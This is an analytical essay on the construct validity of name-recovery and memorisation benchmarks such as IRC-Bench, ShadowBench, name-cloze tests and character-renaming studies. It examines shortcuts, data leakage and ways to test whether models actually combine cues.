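Rosa Parks is still the right answer. December 5 is four days from her arrest, but more than a month from Smith's and nine months from Colvin's, and only Parks's arrest led directly to the boycott. A solver that allows for small errors in dates should name her with confidence. A solver that requires exact dates would give all three women a likelihood of zero. If it answered that the date matched none of them, it would be historically correct but receive no credit.

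Anyone scoring how well models use dates should therefore correct the date or leave the passage out.

Correcting the date alone would not make the passage a test of the routes. Suppose a researcher changes "December" to "March" to see whether the model switches to Colvin. The passage also mentions that the arrest sparked the boycott, which points to Parks. If that cue has a likelihood of 0.99 for Parks and 0.01 for the others, it cancels the effect of "March", and Parks ends up at 96%. A model that still answered "Rosa Parks" would be right, but the researcher might conclude that it had ignored the date. For a fair test, the researcher has to change enough cues for the passage to fit Colvin.

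### Should knowledge count?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should get credit for answers that depend on what it already knows. Aperstein and colleagues see no problem with test targets appearing in a model's training data, because "entity knowledge is the task itself". They argue that people telling stories about their lives leave out names because they expect listeners to know the places and events they mean, so a listener without that knowledge cannot follow. A program that indexes oral histories needs the same knowledge.

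This is a good reason to let a model use its knowledge of who Rosa Parks was, but not its memory of the interview itself. The interviews come from public archives, so a model may have seen them in training.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes the opposite view for AI agents that search the web. Searching matters most when an agent can't rely on memory. An agent that already suspects the answer can use the search engine just to confirm it, so its score mixes what it knows with what it can find. The paper distinguishes this problem from contamination, where the test questions appear in the training data, because a model that has never seen a question may still know enough about the world to answer it. Each LiveBrowseComp question therefore depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built.

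Even these questions require stored knowledge. The answer to one is a piece of software, and the clues include an agency whose acronym is also an English question word (the World Health Organization) and the year of a total solar eclipse in North America. A model would normally know both from training, but it should not know the recent fact that connects the clues to the answer. In terms of the formula, the authors let stored knowledge supply some of the likelihoods but try to ensure that at least one must come from a search.

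Jiang and Ferraro take a position between these two. They study stories, where a reader has to combine background knowledge with the events of the scene, and they argue that memory should be constrained "rather than removed". In their view, a model may use background knowledge about a character's relationships and past but should not recite the script. They therefore replace the characters' names, or instruct models to work from personality and events instead of recalled lines.

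The distinction is reasonable but hard to enforce, because a model can break the instruction without the answer showing it, and a famous line of dialogue may be part of what anyone knows about the character. Replacing names may also remove some of the background knowledge that Jiang and Ferraro want models to keep.

### The claim decides

The disagreement is partly about construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability being tested. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself.

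Validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is fair evidence that it can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

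Aperstein and colleagues propose several uses for IRC-Bench, and these need different evidence. One is to test whether readers could still identify people in an anonymised interview. If a model names the person, the anonymisation has failed equally whether the model recognised the interview or worked out the answer from the cues.

Another proposed use of the benchmark is to measure what models know about regional history and marginalised groups, but a low score doesn't show that a model lacks this knowledge. Further training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on exact names from 13.9% to 38.9%, although none of the training passages had the same targets as the test. The training may have taught it some related facts, but it probably knew most of the answers already and had not learned how to give them.

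Aperstein and colleagues also claim that the benchmark measures how well a model combines cues using what it knows. How the model reached its answers matters most for this claim, which holds only if the answers are right, they came from the cues, the model combined more than one cue, and it would do the same with other texts. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites the testing theorist Michael Kane's principle that strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot make up for weakness in another. The test set is large enough to estimate precisely how often the answers are right, but even a larger one would not show whether they came from the cues or whether the model combined more than one.

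Comparison with other tests could help show what IRC-Bench measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should first set out how an ability relates to others, then check whether scores follow that pattern. If IRC-Bench measures how well models combine cues, scores on it should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of combining evidence than with scores on simple factual questions. More capable models tend to do better on both kinds of test, so checking this would require many models, including some with similar knowledge but different reasoning ability. Aperstein and colleagues tested only three text-generating models.

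Bean and colleagues suggest a more direct check for benchmarks that require world knowledge but are not meant to measure it. They would test the knowledge separately and adjust the scores, so that models don't lose credit for reasoning when they only lacked a fact. In the Montgomery example, researchers would first ask the model when police arrested Claudette Colvin. If it did not know, its failure on the March passage would not be evidence that it can't combine cues. The adjustment corrects for failures caused by missing knowledge, but the score still includes correct answers reached without combining the cues. A model that knows all the dates may still answer "Rosa Parks" from the bus seat alone, and in most passages about a Montgomery bus it will be right.

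## Shortcuts left in the text

Hermann and colleagues replaced the names in CNN and Daily Mail articles with shuffled markers, which stopped models from using memorised facts about people such as Jeremy Clarkson. But they left the words around the markers unchanged, and those words were enough to answer many of the questions. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 of the CNN questions and sorted them by what a reader had to do to fill the blank.

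| What the question required | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Find the same words around a marker in the article | 13 |
| Recognise a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 |
| Use a partial clue | 19 |
| Combine several sentences | 2 |
| Overcome a mistake by the coreference program | 8 |
| Resolve something too ambiguous or hard for a human reader | 17 |

Only two questions required a reader to combine sentences. In eight others, the coreference program grouped the mentions wrongly, so the masking damaged the question.

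Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that scored each marker on features such as how often and how early it appeared, and whether the words next to it matched those next to the blank. The program answered about two thirds of the CNN questions correctly, more than any neural network that Hermann and colleagues had tested. Not every easy question involves a shortcut, because recognising a paraphrase is a real reading skill. But it is a much simpler skill than working out how the people in an article relate to each other, which Hermann and colleagues wanted to test.

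### Giving the model part of the input

A partial-input test removes part of the input that a model should need and checks whether the model can still answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on several reading tests with either the question or the passage missing. On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, which test simple reasoning about short artificial stories, models that never saw the question still got more than half the answers right. On the Children's Book Test, models did about as well with only the last of a passage's 20 sentences as with all of them.

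The CNN questions looked better made by this standard, even though Chen and colleagues had found that many needed little more than matching the words around the blank with the words around a marker in the article. The two results are compatible because a program needs both the question and the article to do this matching, so removing either one prevents the shortcut as well as any reasoning from the text.

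Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset has a shortcut if a model does well on part of the input, but that doing badly doesn't rule one out, because the shortcut may be in the combination of the parts. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input model could detect, then looked for similar patterns in SNLI, a real dataset where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier researchers had labelled some SNLI examples "hard" because a model that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. Feng and colleagues solved 15% of these by adding trivial patterns from the first sentence.

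### Words that the text shares with the answer

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes another kind of matching. Many tests of long documents hide one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask about it. If the question shares words with the sentence, a model can find it by looking for those words. In NoLiMa they share almost none. The hidden sentence might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% on texts of about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words).

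NoLiMa removes a surface shortcut, but it does not require a model to combine cues, because the intended solution is a single association from the opera house to the city. In a recovery task, a model could use the same association and ignore everything else in the passage.

Aperstein and colleagues compare IRC-Bench with NoLiMa and describe the missing words in their own texts as naturally occurring, although GPT-4.1-mini removed the names. The model also left parts of some names in the text. The target "Berkeley Fire of 1923" became "the disastrous fire of 1923 in a California city", which keeps every word of the name except "Berkeley" but would pass a filter that looks for the whole name.

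The scores suggest that such overlap matters for events. Aperstein and colleagues tested a search program that had no training on the task and saw only the names of the 12,337 targets. It ranked the right name first for 48.35% of the event passages but only 14.88% of the place passages. GPT-4o, given no examples, named 34.43% of the events. The search program did slightly worse on events when it had the descriptions (47.25%), which counts against Aperstein and colleagues' suggestion that the descriptions of events are distinctive. A simpler explanation is that an event's name often describes the event, while "Berlin" shares no words with a passage about Berlin with the name removed.

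The search program compares meanings as well as words, so these figures do not show how much it gained from the words that a passage shares with its target's name. A researcher could test this by replacing those words and running the program again. For the Berkeley fire, for example, "the disastrous blaze of the early 1920s" would keep most of the meaning.

### The main scores on IRC-Bench

The benchmark's test set has 4,633 passages. Aperstein and colleagues score each answer under four rules. The strictest accepts only the exact name, the next also accepts a listed alias, and the third accepts an answer that contains the name or is contained in it. The loosest also accepts an answer if at least half of the distinct words in the answer and name combined appear in both.

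| System | Exact name | Loosest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 13.92% | 20.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 17.83% | 25.66% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no examples | 25.71% | 35.94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, five examples | 28.66% | 39.48% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 27.02% | 35.05% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 31.62% | 41.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on the task | 38.94% | 51.59% |

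The loosest rule can accept wrong answers. "University of Nevada" and "University of Kentucky" contain four distinct words in total and share two of them, so one would count as a correct answer for the other. A model can score higher under this rule by learning how the names are usually written.

The rule also affects which system comes first. In a web draft of the paper, Aperstein and colleagues ranked the trained Llama model above their best search program by comparing Llama's 51.59% under the loosest rule with the search program's 42.80% under the alias rule. When both are scored under the alias rule, the search program is slightly ahead, by 42.80% to 41.42%.

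Even the alias scores look unreliable for some systems. For GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.1-mini with five examples, the alias score equals the score under the third rule. The third rule adds about four to eight points for every other text-generating set-up. The exact scores are therefore the safest for comparing models, although they penalise a model that gives a correct name in a different form.

The five examples may also have given away some answers. The target in two of them is the attack on Pearl Harbor, and GPT-4o's score on events rose from 34.43% to 50.18% with the examples in its prompt, the largest rise for any type. Aperstein and colleagues think the Pearl Harbor examples are the likely reason. The rise equals 43 of the 273 event passages. If the attack on Pearl Harbor is also a test target, the prompt contained the answer to every passage about it, which a model could have copied. This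 is easy to check because the lists of training and test targets are public.

### What the single-sentence test can show

IRC-Bench is meant to have what Aperstein and colleagues call "non-locality", which means that no continuous stretch of a passage should identify the target, although the cues together do.

Taken literally, this definition excludes almost every passage. If a passage has even one spare word at either end, the shorter stretch from the first necessary cue to the last still identifies the target. The definition therefore needs a limit on the length of the stretch, and Aperstein and colleagues used a limit of one sentence in their test.

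Some of their own examples fail even that version. "I was born in the capital city of Germany in the early 1930s" identifies Berlin without the three sentences that follow. Others come closer to the definition. In one passage that GPT-4o solved, a former senator remembers a Senate majority leader who handed out committee assignments and later "overcommitted on social programs" as President. Only Lyndon Johnson held both positions, which the passage mentions three sentences apart.

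GPT-4o's score fell from 33.5% on whole passages to 12.9% on single sentences. Neither version of the paper explains how the researchers calculated the second figure, but it is probably an average over sentences. If so, the score could fall this much even if one sentence in each solved passage was enough to solve it. With four sentences per passage, for example, the average would be 8.4%.

GPT-4o solved 67 of the 200 passages when it saw them whole. The number of correct answers from single sentences depends on the average length of the passages, which the rewriting model's instructions set at three to five sentences.

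| Average sentences per passage | Sentences tested | Correct single-sentence answers, at 12.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | about 52 |
| 3 | 600 | about 77 |
| 4 | 800 | about 103 |

If the passages average three or more sentences, there were more correct single-sentence answers than solved passages, so each of the 67 solved passages could contain a sentence that is enough to answer the question on its own. The spread may be less even, since one passage might have three such sentences and another none. If the average is two sentences, at least 15 of the solved passages must have needed more than one, which would be evidence of combining information across sentences. Some of the printed passages do have only two sentences, despite the instructions.

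The gap between 33.5% and 12.9% could also arise from chance. Suppose each passage has three sentences, and each sentence independently has a 12.9% chance of revealing the target. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 0.129)<sup>3</sup> = 33.9%

A solver that answered from each sentence separately and could tell which of its three answers was right would therefore score almost exactly what GPT-4o scored on whole passages. Real sentences are not independent, and choosing the right answer may require the other sentences. Still, a model that cannot combine cues could produce a gap of this size.

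Aperstein and colleagues also conclude that in most cases no single sentence has enough information. That would be true even if all 67 solved passages had a decisive sentence, because GPT-4o failed on the other two thirds of the sample with or without the full text.

A more informative figure would be how many of these 67 passages GPT-4o could also solve from their best single sentence. Combining information across sentences would explain very little of the score if that number were 60, but a lot if it were only 20. If the individual answers were saved, researchers could count these passages without running the model again.

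### Removing a cue

A sentence can contain several cues, so a test of whether a model combines them has to change the cues themselves. One of GPT-4o's mistakes illustrates single-cue association. The narrator remembers a PhD adviser at "the California university starting in 1956", an economist who later won the Nobel Prize and shaped the narrator's approach to game theory. The correct answer is Kenneth Arrow, who taught at Stanford. GPT-4o answered "John Forbes Nash Jr.", who is probably the most famous name in game theory and also a Nobel laureate, but he wasn't supervising economists in California in 1956.

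In another passage, the narrator kept a newspaper clipping about a historic estate by a famous 19th-century author. The correct answer was the author, Harriet Beecher Stowe, but GPT-4o named an estate, Monticello. Aperstein and colleagues say the model attended to the wrong cue. The question also doesn't specify whether to identify the author or the estate, so this example is less clear than the Nash one.

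Wrong answers can reveal an association that led a model astray, but the same habit gives right answers whenever the famous name happens to be correct. To detect it there, a researcher can remove cues one at a time, and then also show each cue alone. The Johnson passage has two main cues, that he was Senate majority leader and that he was President. Different ways of answering would produce different patterns:

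| What the passage contains | Model needs both cues | Model needs only the Senate cue | Either cue is enough | Model always names Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Senate cue only | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| President cue only | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Neither cue | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Removing cues one at a time can miss cues that the model uses. If either of two cues is enough to produce the answer, the model will still give it when one is removed, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model used neither. Showing each cue alone avoids this mistake. Testing every combination of *n* cues takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> versions of the passage. For five cues, that is 32 versions, whereas removing each cue once and showing each one alone takes only ten.

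Deleting words can make a passage clumsy, so a model may fail because of the wording rather than the missing cue. A useful control is to reword the cue without changing its meaning, and to count a failure after removal only if the model still answers correctly after the rewording. A right answer from one cue may also be a reasonable guess. Johnson is the best known of the many people who have led the Senate, so a model given only that cue could name him and still use the other cues when they are present.

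### Changing a cue so that the answer changes

The second problem disappears if the altered passage has a different correct answer. Suppose a passage describes a man who led his party in the US Senate and became President when his predecessor left office before his term ended. The answer is Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded John F. Kennedy. If "Senate" is changed to "House of Representatives", the answer becomes Gerald Ford, who had led the House Republicans and succeeded Richard Nixon.

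A model that always answers Johnson gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. A model that uses only the presidency and guesses the same man both times also scores 50%. Under paired scoring, where a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly, each of these models scores zero. Paired scoring doesn't lower the score of a model that uses both cues, as long as it has learned both men's careers, which a researcher can check with direct questions.

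The pair should also include a change to the other cue, the presidency. If only the chamber changes, a model could learn to use that word alone. Changing "became President" to "never became President" would remove Johnson and Ford as answers, but many other party leaders would still fit, so the researcher would have to add enough detail to identify one of them.

The main practical difficulty is that the whole of an altered passage must fit its new target. In the Montgomery passages, for example, changing the month of an arrest is not enough if the boycott still points to Rosa Parks. Altering an oral history to point to Gerald Ford also makes the story false, because the narrator did not work for him. Researchers therefore have to treat altered passages as invented texts and check each for other possible answers.

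### What the training taught Llama

Training produced the largest gain on IRC-Bench. Aperstein and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 17,971 passages with their answers. They went through the set twice and adjusted only about 6.5 million added parameters, and the computing time cost less than $20. The exact score rose from 13.92% to 38.94%, ahead of GPT-4o, even though none of the 2,468 test targets was an answer in the training set.

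Aperstein and colleagues interpret this as a general skill, because the model could not have memorised the answers. They say it learned the task format, which combinations of cues are informative, and what types of target to expect. Only the second is an ability to combine cues. The other two are habits that suit this benchmark, and the overall gain does not show how much of the improvement comes from them.

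Answer format probably explains only a small part of the gap between the trained and untrained models. An untrained model may give a correct answer in the wrong form, such as "the Marines" for "United States Marine Corps". But accepting aliases raises the untrained model's score by less than one point, to 14.81%, while the trained model reaches 41.42% under the same rule. The search programs can't get the format wrong because they choose from a fixed list, yet training raised the best one's score from 16.64% to 35.38%.

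Expecting the right type of target may have helped more. The answer is a place in nearly half the benchmark's passages and a person in fewer than one in seven. When a passage mentions an unnamed city and an unnamed politician, a model that has seen thousands of examples can guess that the city is the answer. Of the untrained Llama model's wrong answers, 31% were of the wrong type, or about a quarter of all its answers. The exact score rose by 25 points, so better guesses about type could account for the whole rise only if nearly all of those wrong-type answers became right, and a model that guesses the answer is a city still has to identify which city.

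The rewriting model's style is harder to rule out. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the training and test passages, and it replaced names with phrases of a similar kind:

- "a major public university in Northern California" for the University of California, Berkeley
- "a Pacific island territory" for Hawaii
- "the capital city of Germany" for Berlin

A model that trains on thousands of these phrases can learn to recover the names they replace. If one training passage has "the capital city of France" in place of Paris, the model can learn a pattern that also works for "the capital city of Germany", even though the two passages have different targets. The model still needs to know Germany's capital, but it doesn't need to combine the phrase with anything else in the passage.

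Aperstein and colleagues argue that using OpenAI models to write and check the passages did not favour OpenAI's models, since a Llama model came first. But that Llama model had been trained on almost 18,000 passages written by GPT-4.1-mini, so it would also have done well if familiarity with GPT-4.1-mini's writing were a large advantage.

### Passages from the same interview

Aperstein and colleagues assigned targets at random, with 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, so passages from the same interview can appear in both the training and test sets. The benchmark has about 16 passages per transcript, each with a different target. They do not report how many transcripts contributed to more than one set, but nearly every test passage should share an interview with at least one training passage. If a test passage has just three others from the same interview, the chance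 that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 97%. With 15 others, it is practically 100%.

The training passages may contain the test answers. The rule was to remove one target's name from each passage and leave the other names in. Suppose "Redwood City" was a training target and "Montgomery Ward" a test target. The training passage could describe someone who left the Navy in 1966 and worked in the warehouse "at Montgomery Ward in a California city", while the test passage describes the same job and asks for the employer. No target would appear in both sets, but the model would already have been trained on the answer alongside the same cues.

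How often this happens is unknown. GPT-4.1-mini often removed more names than it had to, which would reduce the problem. Searching the training passages for the names of test targets from the same interviews would measure the frequency directly.

A few further experiments could separate these explanations:

- Divide the data by transcript as well as by target, so that no interview appears in both sets.
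- Have people, or a different model, rewrite the test passages from the named versions. If the trained model's advantage shrinks but the untrained models do as well as before, much of the gain came from GPT-4.1-mini's style.
- Train another copy of Llama on the same passages with the answers shuffled among targets of the same type. It could learn the format and the mix of types, but not which cues go with which answers.

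Even if a large gain remained, the model might only have become better at choosing the most informative phrase in a passage and naming whatever goes with it. That skill would transfer to new targets. Only the tests that change cues could distinguish this single-cue association from combining several cues.

### Clues in ShadowBench's answer choices

Each ShadowBench question has four options, so a model can sometimes find the answer by ruling out the wrong ones. Maharjan and Liu found three ways to do this without identifying anyone, and changed the benchmark after finding each one.

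Maharjan and Liu's first version removed only the names, so a model could match a description containing "she" to the one option that also contained "she". In the second version, they replaced the pronouns with "the subject". They also required the people in the wrong options to be within 25 years of the target, because models had used dates to tell a pioneer of the 1950s from a chief executive of the 2020s. Models could still use terms that reveal gender, such as "Best Actress" or "WTA", the women's professional tennis tour, so for the third version they took all the wrong options from people of the target's gender.

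These clues can raise a model's score a lot. A model that can tell only the gender of the person in the description and in each option could rule out the options that don't match and guess among the rest. If each of the three wrong options has an even chance of being about someone of the other gender, the model would be right 47% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

The actual effect was smaller. Maharjan and Liu tested each version on two small open models, with questions in six sets by profession and fame. These are the unweighted averages across the six sets:

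| Model | Names removed | Pronouns and eras fixed | Genders matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 56.0% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 48.5% | 47.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, with reasoning | 42.7% | 43.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, without reasoning | 37.8% | 40.1% | 39.2% |

Maharjan and Liu say the drop in scores on the third version confirms that the last change was needed. Qwen's averages fell after both rounds of changes, and its score with reasoning on famous actors fell from 57% to 48% and then 44%. Llama's averages hardly changed, and without reasoning it did slightly better on the third version than on the first. Llama may not have been good enough at elimination to use the clues. Maharjan and Liu note that written reasoning gives a model more room both to identify the person and to find shortcuts.

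Qwen's decline may be partly because matching the options makes the test harder even for models that don't use shortcuts. Two tennis champions of the same gender and generation have similar careers, so a model that identifies the right person can still confuse facts about the two.

Some clues about dates remain. Maharjan and Liu chose a 25-year limit because a ten-year limit would leave too few people to choose from, while a 50-year limit would let models separate silent films from computer-generated effects. Even 25 years is enough to separate someone who became famous in 1980 from someone who did so in 2005. They acknowledge that the most capable models occasionally use such clues. They tested those models only on the final version, so they did not measure how much the earlier changes affected those models.

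The usual partial-input test would miss these clues, for the reason Feng and colleagues gave. An option that mentions 1980 helps a model only if the model can compare it with a date in the description, so a model that saw only the four options could score 25% on a benchmark full of era clues. A more sensitive test would keep the options but replace the description with its suspected clues, such as "a woman who was active in the 1980s". Any score reliably above 25% would then come from the era or gender, because the model would have nothing else to identify the person by.

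## Recognising the source text

A benchmark with no shortcuts in its wording or answer choices may still be easy for a model that was trained on the original passage. The model can supply the missing name from memory without using the cues in the text. To detect this recall, researchers ask the model for something that the passage doesn't reveal.

### The name cloze

In a cloze test, the reader fills in a blank. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used one to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorised. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained one person's name and no other names of any kind. They hid the name, told the model that it had seen the passage in training, and required a one-word guess.

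In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator is about to interview a man she knows nothing about, and she curses someone for not giving her a short biography of him. GPT-4 correctly gave the missing name as Kate, although nothing in the passage favours Kate over any other name.

One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did far better than that on some books, and these five had GPT-4's highest scores:

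| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *The Scarlet Letter* | 74% | 29% |
| *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* | 72% | 11% |
| *Emma* | 70% | 10% |

GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on novels from before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

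GPT-4 tended to score higher on books with more text online. Chang and colleagues searched the web for exact ten-word strings from each book. Among books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Among later books, most of them still in copyright, it was 0.37. Many of the later books' matches were short quotations in reviews and study guides, so a model could learn parts of a novel without being trained on a full copy. Chang and colleagues suggest that a book's popularity explains both how often its text appears online and how well the model has memorised it.

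Memory of a book can also affect tasks that don't ask for a name. When GPT-4 dated 250-word passages, it was wrong by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. For a famous novel, GPT-4 may have identified the book and remembered when it came out, rather than inferring the date from the passage's language and from details such as aeroplanes, as researchers usually assume.

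### Newer models

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on models released in 2024, using passages from 20 popular novels. GPT-4o filled in 38.6% of the names correctly. Larger models had memorised more, with Llama 3.1 scoring 8.5% in its 8B version and 33.1% in its 405B version. Scores were close to zero on novels published in 2024, which were probably not in the models' training data.

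Srivastava and colleagues also corrected a weakness in the original test by using a more even mix of names. So many of the earlier passages had "Alice" as the answer that a model could do well by recognising the book and naming its heroine every time. GPT-4's 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* therefore shows that it knew the book, but not that it remembered 98 separate passages.

Most books are much less familiar to models than these novels. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested 12,916 books, half of which had seven or fewer reviews on Goodreads. None of their models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged more than 17%. The human score of 0% that they compare this with came from guessing the names of characters in fiction. Their own sample, however, was 71% nonfiction, and they also hid the names of places and organisations, which a reader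 can sometimes work out.

Jia and Nagaraj estimate that including a book in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books, raised the scores of OpenAI's models by two to three percentage points, or 21–23% of their average score. The effect was larger for less popular books, which have fewer quotations and summaries online to substitute for the full text. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* argues that the estimate is an artefact of the study's method and its narrow measure of performance. The method compares books by year of publication, because Books3 contains far more books from some years than others. This works only if the year has no other effect on how well models know a book. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for Goodreads ratings and reviews, but those may not capture everything people write about a book online.

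### Naming the source

A simpler test gives the model a passage and asks where it comes from. In Srivastava and colleagues' study, GPT-4o named the title and author of 92.3% of the English passages but filled in only 38.6% of the hidden names. Recognising a book evidently requires much less memorisation than reproducing a detail from it.

Some of this recognition comes from single cues, such as a character's name. When the researchers hid the name, their models' average score for naming the book fell from 63.8% to 33.6%. A reader who sees the name Huckleberry in a story about a boy on a river can name the novel without having read it.

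A model can even identify who wrote a text it has never seen. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author 55% of the time, without a list of candidates or web access. It could not have memorised the reviews, so it must have recognised the authors from their style and what they wrote about.

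A model can correctly answer "where does this come from?" by recalling the source, by associating a single cue with it, or by inferring it from context. The name cloze, in which the model fills in a missing name, is better evidence of memory because the rest of the passage does not supply that name.

### The same format as a reasoning test

Apart from the instructions, a name-cloze question looks the same as a recovery task, since both show a short passage and ask for a missing name. Chang and colleagues count a correct answer as evidence of memory, while Aperstein and colleagues count it as evidence that the model combined cues in the passage.

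Both can be right, because passages differ in whether the remaining cues determine the answer. In a good name-cloze passage, the cues are about equally likely whichever name is missing, so they cancel out of the probability formula and leave only the priors. Someone who doesn't know the book can do no better than guess "Mary". In a good recovery passage, the cues make one candidate much more likely than the others.

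Some passages do not suit the purpose of their test. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, someone takes his family to the farm with seed yams, hoes and machetes after the first heavy rains. The answer is Okonkwo, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. Okonkwo is probably the best-known yam farmer in fiction, so a person who knew the novel only by reputation might guess him from the yams alone.

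IRC-Bench has the opposite problem, because some of its passages give too few cues to identify the target. Its description of Solomon Goodman, for example, fits a great many people. If a model named him, it most likely recognised the interview or the name had leaked. Researchers could therefore use such passages as a memory test within the benchmark. They would choose those with obscure targets, to rule out lucky guesses at famous names, and check how often models answer correctly. Any score well above zero would suggest that memory or leaked names may also be raising scores on the rest of the benchmark.

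### Renaming the characters

Jiang and Ferraro tried to remove source recall from six story benchmarks by changing the characters' names. They used three methods, shown here with Sheldon from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*:

- a placeholder, such as P0
- a name from the same culture, such as Andrew
- a name from another culture, such as Jie Zhang

The first test was whether renaming made the source harder to recognise. Three models were asked to name the work after reading excerpts from 40 television series, films and novels. There were 200 excerpts, averaging about 312 words.

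| Names in the excerpt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Placeholders | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Jiang and Ferraro interpret the high scores in the first row as evidence that the models remember the scripts well. But the speakers in the example they print are Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard, and anyone who has heard of the series could name it from that list. The drop in scores after renaming shows that the names helped, but not how much of the dialogue the models remembered.

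They also suggest that names from a distant culture disrupt the stored association more. A simpler explanation is that the new names are misleading cues. An excerpt full of Chinese names looks like part of a Chinese story, so a model may be less likely to name an American sitcom as the source.

The next table shows scores on the six benchmarks before and after renaming. The tasks use different scoring rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

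| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking in a TV scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the culprit in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarise a TV episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Link mentions of a film character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Answer questions about *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
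| Choose a character's personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

GPT-4o lost 46.2 points at guessing speakers but only 4 on personality. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that tasks about who did or said something depend on memorised text, whereas questions about personality encourage inference. Llama doesn't fit this pattern, because it lost 16 points on personality and less than 3 on questions about *Friends*. The personality test may also have had only 50 questions, since all its reported scores are even whole numbers. GPT-4o's 4-point loss would then be a difference of two questions.

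### Why guessing speakers becomes a different task

Jiang and Ferraro want renaming to block only verbatim memory, but in the speaker task it also blocks general knowledge of the characters.

In a scene printed by Jiang and Ferraro, one speaker argues that "just because Penny and I are very different people" does not mean they are a bad couple. To answer "Leonard", a model only needs to know that Leonard and Penny are a couple, even if it hasn't memorised the line. Jiang and Ferraro consider this kind of background knowledge legitimate.

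Suppose that Penny becomes Xiaoling and Leonard becomes Jie. The model has to answer "Jie", but nothing it learned in training connects that name to Xiaoling or to anything else about Leonard. It has to find the connection in the scene, or recognise the original characters and work out their new names. A model that knows the series very well but remembers none of it verbatim would therefore lose marks too.

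Jiang and Ferraro anticipated part of this problem and gave the models short character descriptions written by GPT-4. These descriptions made little difference to the scores. The description of Monica from *Friends*, which begins "Responsible, caring, and organized", is much less useful than knowing who her brother and friends are and what her job is.

The new names may also have introduced errors. The paper says that cross-cultural renaming kept each character's gender, but its list for *Friends* changes Monica to Bojing and Joey to Cuixia, and an appendix labels the same list "with gender swap". A description generated from the renamed script calls Bojing "he". If the dialogue still calls the character "she", the model has to deal with a contradiction that was not in the original.

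Before renaming, GPT-4o scored about 17 points higher than the other two models. After renaming, all three scored between 29.7% and 32.0%. Four characters speak in the printed scene, so a blind guess there would be right 25% of the time. With the names changed, the models may have been doing little more than guessing.

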